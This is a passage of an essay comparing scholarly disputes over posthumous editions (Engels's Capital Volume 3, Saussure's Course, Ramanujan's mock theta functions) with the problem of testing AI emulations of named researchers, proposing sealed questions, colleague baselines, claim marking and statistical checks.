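The sharpest disputes concern Marx's law that the rate of profit tends to fall. If surplus value ($s$) always equals wages ($v$), the rate falls as firms spend more on machines and less on wages. A firm that spends £50 on each earns 50 per cent, while one that spends £80 on machines and £20 on wages earns 20 per cent. But Marx also listed influences that counteract the fall, and scholars disagree about whether he expected the rate to fall in the long run despite them.

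Engels wrote into the text, without marking the words as his own, that in practice the rate of profit will fall in the long run. This makes Marx sound sure of it. Moseley agrees that the sentence is misleading, but adds that Engels also cut words from Marx's own chapter title that connected the falling rate with "the advance of capitalist production", which suggests a long-run fall. Engels therefore added false evidence for one reading of Marx while removing genuine evidence for it.

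Engels's change to a single word may have had more influence. Marx remarked in brackets that the concentration of capital would make capitalist production "shake" if nothing worked against it. Engels deleted the brackets, changed "shake" to "collapse", and ended a section with the remark. Vollgraf and Jungnickel think this probably encouraged the socialists of the time who expected capitalism to break down, though they cannot show how many people would have believed it anyway.

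Heinrich is more concerned about the unfinished state of the draft. Marx began his section on credit by writing that an analysis of the credit system lay outside his plan. Engels changed this to "an exhaustive analysis" and turned the notes that followed into eleven chapters. Heinrich thinks Marx had not decided whether a general theory of credit was possible, or whether credit depends too much on the banks of a particular country and period. In his view, Engels hid the question by printing the notes as if they were an answer. Moseley accepts that most of this material does not belong in the volume and would have moved it to the end or held it back. But he blames Marx, who had put it there, and says that Engels was only trying to include everything.

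Heinrich and Moseley also disagree about a sentence on crises. Marx wrote that a closer study of the overproduction of capital belonged to an account of how capital appears in practice, where he would deal with interest and credit. Engels replaced this with a promise that the analysis would follow later. Heinrich thinks Marx meant a different work, and that Engels therefore reversed his meaning. Moseley replies that the promise is accurate because the book does go on to discuss interest and credit.

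Moseley concludes that Engels made the draft look more finished than it was but, with small exceptions, changed almost none of its content. His own list of exceptions makes this hard to accept. Besides the sentence about the long-run fall, the list includes a paragraph Engels left out, which Moseley says shows that Marx did not make the error in his theory of prices that critics have argued about for more than a century. If Moseley is right about the paragraph, an unfaithful edition led people to judge the theory wrong because of an error Marx did not make.

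Heinrich has a stronger case when he says that Engels's readers could not tell which solutions were Marx's. But he also denies that Engels's text is the third volume of *Capital*. He says much the same about Marx's manuscript, because Marx had not solved many of the problems in it. His position resembles Bruno Walter's reported view of Mahler's Tenth, though Heinrich wants scholars to read the draft.

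Vygodsky (1995), in *What Was It Actually That Engels Published*, defended the edition although he had helped to expose one of its mistakes. He thinks it is unfair to judge Engels by how closely he matched Marx's draft, because the draft recorded Marx's research and Engels had to produce an exposition of the theory. Nobody knows how Marx would have decided each case, so when Vollgraf and Jungnickel say that some passages do not belong in the third volume, Vygodsky asks how they know. The question is fair, but for the same reason nobody can say that Engels decided as Marx would have. Vygodsky's argument also gives no reason for leaving insertions unmarked.

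Engels's first critics wanted him to change more. In 1894 the economist Werner Sombart complained that Engels had edited with reverence and should have cut the endless repetitions. Heinrich thinks Engels had two incompatible aims, to preserve an authentic draft and to give the labour movement a usable book. When friends later asked the Marxist writer Karl Kautsky to correct the edition against the manuscript, he refused because readers would have no guarantee that his version was closer to Marx's thinking. He said that critics could judge for themselves only if someone printed all the manuscripts, and predicted that the result would interest a few dozen scholars.

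The draft of 1864–65 may not be the right standard. Heinrich (2016) argues that Marx came to question some of its results in the 1870s. Engels's preface supports this on one point, where he reports that Marx spent years studying Russian statistics on landownership and meant to use them in a new version of the part on rent. Even a perfect reproduction of the draft would leave out that planned revision.

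Paul Cockshot (1997) asked on a mailing list why a document's status should depend on whether Marx or Engels wrote it. Authorship shouldn't matter to an economist who wants to know what causes crises, and Engels's additions deserve the same scrutiny as Marx's sentences. It does matter to anyone who cites *Capital*, Volume 3 as evidence of what Marx thought, as people on both sides of the argument about collapse did. The journal *Capital & Class* was still publishing on the question when *Did Engels’ editing of Capital, Volume 3 distort Marx’s analysis* (2024) appeared.

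### Saussure's lectures

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure gave three courses on general linguistics in Geneva between 1907 and 1911, and died in 1913 without turning them into a book. His colleagues Charles Bally and Albert Sechehaye, who had not attended the lectures, found very little in his papers, so they collected students' notebooks and rewrote them as one continuous text, based mainly on the third course. They admitted in the preface that Saussure might not have approved. The *Course in General Linguistics* came out in 1916 and became a founding text of structuralism, which explains each part of a language or culture by its relations to the other parts.

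Saussure had said most of this in his lectures, so scholars could check the book against his students' notes. Robert Godel described the sources in 1957, and Rudolf Engler's critical edition, which began to appear in the late 1960s, printed the book's text beside the matching passages from the notebooks. Bally and Sechehaye never saw the fullest record of the third course, Émile Constantin's notebooks, which reached the Geneva library only in 1958.

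One of the book's best-known statements, that a language contains only differences "without positive terms", passed this test, since Constantin's notes contain it in nearly the same words. Saussure meant that a word or sound is defined by its contrast with the others in the language. The notes also show that he immediately qualified the statement, saying that it holds when we consider the sounds or the meanings separately. The editors kept the qualification, though people who quote the statement often drop it.

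The last sentence of Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics* appears in none of his students' notes, and the book's editors, Bally and Sechehaye, seem to have written it themselves as a conclusion. It declares that the only true object of linguistics is language studied "in and for itself", and generations of linguists took it as Saussure's reason for setting aside speakers and society. Saussure had promised his students a linguistics of speech, the use that individuals make of a language, but never reached it. The editors mention this in their preface, yet their final sentence reads as if he had ruled the subject out.

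In 1996 a bundle of Saussure's own manuscripts turned up in the orangery of his family's house in Geneva. It included drafts of a book on what he called the double essence of language, which Simon Bouquet and Engler published in 2002. In these drafts Saussure insists that nobody can identify a linguistic form apart from its meaning, and that both depend on differences, which confirms that the idea about differences was his. The drafts are also more hesitant than the *Course*, with blanks and sentences that break off. But scholars usually date them to the 1890s, so they are weak evidence of what he would have published twenty years later.

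There is no comparable way to check whether the last sentence is correct, because it is a recommendation about what linguists should study. Linguists who study speech in its social setting have good reasons to reject it, but they no longer have reason to blame Saussure for it.

### Ramanujan's last functions

In January 1920, three months before his death, Ramanujan wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy about functions that he called mock theta functions. An ordinary theta function is an infinite sum such as $1+2q+2q^4+2q^9+\dots$, where the exponents are square numbers and $q$ is a number, possibly complex, of size less than 1. Such functions have hidden symmetries, which let mathematicians work out how they behave as $q$ approaches a root of unity, that is, a number such as $-1$ with some power equal to 1. One of Ramanujan's examples was

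$$f(q)=1+\frac{q}{(1+q)^2}+\frac{q^4}{(1+q)^2(1+q^2)^2}+\dots$$

As $q$ approaches $-1$, the denominators shrink towards zero and $f(q)$ grows without limit in size. Ramanujan compared it with a function built from theta functions,

$$b(q)=(1-q)(1-q^3)(1-q^5)\cdots(1-2q+2q^4-2q^9+\dots)$$

and stated that $f(q)+b(q)$ approaches 4. So $b(q)$ cancels the growth at $-1$. Near $q=i$, the square root of $-1$, he had to subtract $b(q)$ instead of adding it.

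Ramanujan called a function "mock" if theta functions could cancel its growth near each root of unity in this way, but no single theta function could do so near all of them. He gave 17 examples and said he had not proved that they had the second property, though he found it "inconceivable" that one theta function would be enough. His letter gave no theory to show what the examples had in common. In 1976 the American mathematician George Andrews found a sheaf of pages that Ramanujan had written late in his life in the library of Trinity College, Cambridge. They contained many more formulas about these functions, almost all without proofs.

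Sander Zwegers supplied the theory in his 2002 doctoral thesis. He showed that adding a specific missing part to each of Ramanujan's examples gives it symmetries like those of a theta function. The completed functions belong to a type that grew out of work by Hans Maass in 1949, so Ramanujan could not have explained his examples in these terms.

Zwegers did not check whether Ramanujan's examples of mock theta functions fitted Ramanujan's own description. Michael Griffin, Ken Ono and Larry Rolen did so in 2013, proving that no single theta function cancels all the growth of any of the examples. They had to decide what Ramanujan meant by a theta function, and under the broad modern sense they chose, he was right. In the same year Robert Rhoades showed that Ramanujan's definition is not equivalent to the modern one based on Zwegers's work. Mathematicians have good reason to use the modern definition,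 since it led to far more results, but it is a successor to Ramanujan's idea.

None of these proofs shows how Ramanujan found his examples, just as Wiles's proof does not show what Fermat had in mind. Ramanujan usually worked on a slate and copied out only the results. Some of those results were wrong, including claims he sent Hardy in 1913 about how precisely he could count the prime numbers.

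## How should an emulated researcher's new work be judged?

Mathematicians proved Ramanujan's claims about his last functions without knowing how he had thought of them. People who want an emulated researcher usually cannot check its work by proof, and hope to rely on a particular person's judgement instead. Several existing proposals for using imitations of people differ in whether the imitation has to resemble anyone in particular.

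### Proposals for imitating people

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described an ideal called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as she would if she also had the machine. She can therefore consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies. HCH defines a good answer by what one person would say, so it depends heavily on fidelity to her, and it places her in a situation that nobody has ever been in.

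Arbital's *Against mimicry* discusses a simpler "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The user is never in the AI's position, so the article suggests imagining that she operates the AI by remote control. The makers of an emulated researcher also have to specify the situation they imagine the researcher in, because she might give one answer after five minutes and another after a month of experiments. *Against mimicry* concludes that the copycat is more sensible than it first appears but "seriously flawed".

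In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the AI company Conjecture proposes reproducing human-like reasoning in systems whose builders understand most of the parts and can predict what the whole can do. These systems don't need to emulate a particular person. Conjecture's test is that, in any scheme that relies on people, emulations should be able to replace them without drastically changing how the scheme works. The company's current page on *Cognitive Emulation* is mainly about automating business workflows, with language models trained for specific tasks and used sparingly.

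Hubinger and colleagues propose having a model predict human research. They think careful use of such predictions is the safest known way to get work out of AI, but only up to the level of work that some person or group could plausibly have produced. They also warn that a careless user could easily bypass the precautions.

### How close do current imitations come?

Imitations of named researchers already exist. Authors 39, a platform hosted at MIT, offers "AI researcher twins" that have learned from public papers. *DeepConnect* (2026) describes a system that gives the abstracts of a researcher's papers to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, so that a possible collaborator can rehearse questions before contacting the researcher.

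*MirrorMind* includes a test on 200 scientists in which two language models had to pick, from ten candidates, the paper each scientist wrote next. With MirrorMind's memory of the scientist, the models were right 49 and 52 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Without it, they were still right 37 and 42 per cent of the time, perhaps because the question included some of the scientist's recent papers. The memory therefore added only 10 to 12 percentage points. The models with the memory were right about 70 per cent of the time when asked whether a scientist had worked on a given topic, which can be checked against the scientist's publications. Both models were fairly small, and a stronger one might do better.

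Studies of ordinary people show how easily a good score can mislead. Suppose answers to a survey question average 60 out of 100, and people typically differ from the average by 10. Someone who always predicts 60 will typically be off by only 10 points, without knowing anything about anyone. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found that always predicting the average was more accurate than language models given a description of each person, in all four of its datasets. With the average answer subtracted, the models' predictions explained only 2 to 11 per cent of how individuals differed.

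People's inconsistency accounts for only part of the failure. When participants answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61 per cent of the variation in how they differed from the average persisted. Further training on human answers made both models that Ahn and colleagues examined worse at predicting how a particular person would depart from the average on a particular question. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality from people's writing, also warns that a low average error is not evidence of individual likeness.

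A researcher's papers carry information specific to her. *MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026) used researchers' past publications to predict what their next papers would cite, counting only works they had not cited before. On a standard measure, its rankings scored 6.3 to 6.9 times as high as rankings based on the publications of other researchers with similar topics. This is encouraging for anyone building an emulation, but predicting what a researcher will cite falls far short of predicting her conclusions.

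### Sealed answers and a colleague for comparison

Testers should first ask an emulation questions drawn from papers that the researcher wrote after the emulation's source material ends, and record its answers before anyone compares them with the papers. The Grand Duke of Tuscany's seal on Viviani's draft similarly fixed the text before comparison, but it did not cover what Viviani added later. The testers should therefore also fix the model, its instructions and the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise the builders could run the emulation fifty times and submit the answer they liked best.

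The wording of the questions can reveal the answers. When Pandey and colleagues added the title of the next paper to a researcher's history, the share of cases in which one of their methods found a relevant work rose by 7 to 21 percentage points, and adding the abstract raised it by another 10 to 12. A question that paraphrases the hidden abstract would mostly test reading comprehension.

The testers should also build an emulation of a close colleague, using the same model and a similar amount of text, and ask it the same questions. Eybler and Süssmayr both knew Mozart, and Krebs imitated Bach well enough to pass for him, so likeness to a teacher or a school is easier to achieve than likeness to one person. If the colleague's emulation comes just as close to the hidden papers, the researcher's emulation may have learned the field but little about her. The colleague needs to be a close one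 because it is much easier to tell a researcher from strangers than from a coauthor. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model did better than chance at matching researchers it had never seen to papers that the testers had withheld, but the wrong options came from other authors in the collection, and the testers had removed the paper's coauthors.

Other judges should check separately whether each answer is correct, because Engels could depart from Marx's manuscript and still be right. They cannot use the hidden paper as the answer key, since the researcher may have made a mistake in it. Each answer also needs more than one judge. When two committees reviewed the same papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

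### Marked passages and a second team

Readers of Cooke's score can see which notes are Mahler's, whereas readers of *The Garden of Eden* could not tell what the publisher had changed. An emulation's answer should follow Cooke's example and mark each claim according to its support:

| Mark | What the researcher's own writing contains | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | A passage that makes the claim | The vocal parts of the Requiem in Mozart's hand |
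| Inferred | Several passages that point towards it, though none makes it | Cooke's counterpoint, built from Mahler's themes |
| Unsupported | Nothing on this point | Süssmayr's Sanctus, if there was no sketch |

Current systems mostly give cruder warnings. Authors 39 states that its answers do not reflect the real researchers' current views, which is honest but applies equally to every sentence. *DeepConnect* has a better design, telling its model to rely only on the publication record and to acknowledge when a topic falls outside it. But a model can ignore an instruction, so a person still has to read the passages behind each mark. The testers can also delete those passages and run the emulation again. If the emulation makes the same claim with the same confidence, the claim probably came from the rest of the record or from the model's general training.

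Finally, two teams should each build the emulation from the same papers, without contact, and publish the points on which their versions disagree. Differences between Eybler's and Süssmayr's orchestral parts show where Mozart's draft left the choice open, and differences between the two emulations would do the same for a researcher's papers. Both teams need the same brief, since different aims can also produce different versions, as when Callahan made two very different books from Ellison's drafts for two kinds of reader.

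Agreement between the teams would be weaker evidence. If both start from the same language model, they may agree because of what that model learned from everyone else's writing, much as Süssmayr may have agreed with Eybler by copying him. Using different models would help, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

### Twenty hidden questions

Suppose a researcher has spent ten years studying how to detect deception in language models and has four finished papers that nobody outside her group has seen. The testers draw 20 questions from the papers, such as whether a detector built for one model will work on another. An emulation of her and an emulation of a coauthor both answer them. An editor rewrites the answers in the same plain style, because an imitation can sound right and still get the person's views wrong, as some of the machine's imitations of Dennett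 did. Judges who have read the hidden papers then choose the answer closer to what she wrote, without knowing which emulation produced it.

If her emulation knows nothing about her that the coauthor's lacks, each choice is a coin toss. The probability that hers wins at least $k$ times out of 20 is

$$P(X\ge k)=\frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{i=k}^{20}\binom{20}{i}$$

For $k=15$ this is $21{,}700/1{,}048{,}576$, or about 0.02. For $k=12$ it is about 0.25. Fifteen wins are therefore hard to attribute to luck, but luck alone would produce 12 or more in about a quarter of such tests.

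A score of 12 does not show that the emulation has failed. Even if it were closer to her 60 per cent of the time, it would reach 15 wins in only about one test in eight. The testers would need about 150 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that advantage at the usual one-in-twenty significance level, and few researchers publish enough to supply that many.

Fifteen wins may also be less impressive than they look, because the questions come from only four papers. In the extreme case, all five questions from a paper would go the same way, and 15 wins would mean winning on three papers out of four. Tossing a coin for each paper would do at least that well 31 per cent of the time. The testers should therefore spread the questions over as many papers as they can. They should also report how often the emulation reached her actual conclusion, since the closer of two answers can still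 be wrong about what she thought.

The total can hide a difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Suppose the emulation won 9 of the 10 questions closest to her earlier work and 6 of the 10 furthest from it. Nine or more wins out of 10 would happen by luck about 1 per cent of the time, but six or more would happen 38 per cent of the time. Results from Pandey and colleagues provide some evidence of such a decline. One method they tested placed at least one correct work in its top 100 for 37 per cent of cases when any citation counted. That fell to 32 per cent when they excluded works the researcher had already cited, and to 29 per cent when they also excluded works that recent coauthors had cited.

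She chose to work on all 20 questions, even the furthest one, presumably because she expected to get somewhere. Users will want to ask about problems she avoided or never heard of, and an emulation could win all 20 comparisons and still be a poor guide to those. A score of 12 also wouldn't show that the coauthor's emulation could replace hers on such problems, because two people who agree within their shared field may disagree sharply outside it.

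### What a living researcher can settle

The test most like this one used AI agents, not emulations. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and paid computing time. One question was about the structure of the "personas" that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

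They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, and both authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and soon gave them up. They then kept refining a negative result instead of starting again, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second system, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, and the result may not hold for long.

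The agents were not trying to imitate the authors, so the grades measure the quality of the research, not its fidelity. Their first hypotheses still resembled the authors', so an emulation that proposes what the researcher would have tried first may have learned little about her in particular. The testers could also show it a disappointing result that she faced and ask what to do next, since the agents departed furthest from good practice after such results.

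The two authors who graded the agents' work knew that a machine had written it, and each already preferred a solution of their own. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that both facts could have biased the grades, though they think the papers were too poor for this to matter. The risk of bias would be greater with an emulation, because its answer would be attributed to the researcher. She might dismiss a good answer that embarrasses her, or adopt a well-argued one that she would never have reached alone.

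A living researcher can settle more about her emulation's fidelity than any document can about a completion of Mozart's work. She can point out that the emulation has misread one of her papers. She can also answer questions she has never considered, and testers can compare her answers with the emulation's. They should get her answers in writing before she sees the emulation's, and ask her again some weeks later. How often her earlier and later answers agree shows how much agreement testers can reasonably expect from the emulation.

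Her approval does not make an answer correct, and a quick reply may not be her considered view. She may also be wrong about her own thinking. Pandey and colleagues asked authors which earlier works had shaped their papers. In the 313 papers with complete reference lists, about one in ten of the works that authors named were missing from the references. A program that looked for passages describing how a paper built on an earlier work found them for only 7.6 per cent of the named works it could check. The program makes mistakes, and the authors chose partly from a shortlist, so neither the program's results nor the authors' answers are clearly right.

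### Where an emulation differs from a completion

An emulation is much easier to examine than a completion. Testers can ask an emulation the same question a hundred times, remove a paper from its sources to see what changes, or ask which result would change its answer. Süssmayr completed Mozart's Requiem once, and nobody could ask him to do it again without the Introit in front of him.

The repeated answers show how much the model varies, which may have little to do with how much the researcher would. If she could have answered either way, a faithful emulation should sometimes give each answer, and a hundred identical answers would be a fault. A realistic amount of variation doesn't guarantee fidelity either. In one of the comparisons by Ahn and colleagues, further training raised the spread of a model's predictions across people from 63 to 93 per cent of the real spread, but the predictions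 matched each individual less well.

An emulation is harder to test in another respect, because the language model may have been trained on the later papers used as the hidden test, or on talks and drafts based on them, before the builders gave it the researcher's earlier work. Cooke could not have seen a finished version of Mahler's Tenth, because none existed. Pandey and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such exposure for their trained models. They partly address the problem with an old word-matching method that needs no prior training, but nobody could build an emulation that way. Asking the model to recite the hidden paper would catch only the most obvious cases. Using unpublished papers, as Kirgis and colleagues did, is safer, though it makes large tests difficult.

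The hidden papers may be partly the work of a language model. Pandey and colleagues, for example, report that they used AI tools to edit their text and create code. An emulation that matches such a paper may be matching another AI system as well as the researcher. A similar risk made Hubinger and colleagues wary of predicting text from the AI era.

Most importantly, an emulation, unlike Cooke and Payne, usually has no sketch or draft of the answer to work from. Pandey and colleagues saw a gain from a title alone, which suggests that even a few lines of the researcher's notes on the new problem would help. A user who can get such notes should give them to the emulation and mark which parts of the answer rest on them.

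### Correct work or a trusted person

Someone could reasonably object that these tests should check whether the work is correct, not whether it is faithful to the original researcher. Wiles's proof is no less valid because Fermat would not have written it, and a user who can check an answer doesn't need to know whose it is. Conjecture makes a related distinction. People who trust a copy of a human mind trust it because they trust the copying process, but the copy remains a black box. Conjecture would rather build a system that people can understand directly.

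Checking work may also be easier than producing good work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so it is unclear whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.

People turned to a known person because they could not check the answers themselves. A reader commenting on *Cognitive Emulation* similarly argued that simplified copies of a human brain lose much of their value, which was that "you knew and trusted a particular human".

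The reply is right about why people want emulations, but no test can establish as much fidelity as it requires. Testers can measure fidelity only on questions the researcher has answered, so users have to assume that a good score carries over to questions she hasn't. People also trust her partly for habits that an emulation may lack, such as noticing that an experiment has failed and starting again, or admitting that a problem is beyond her. Testers can check for some of these habits if she kept records of abandoned projects, which her published papers usually leave out.
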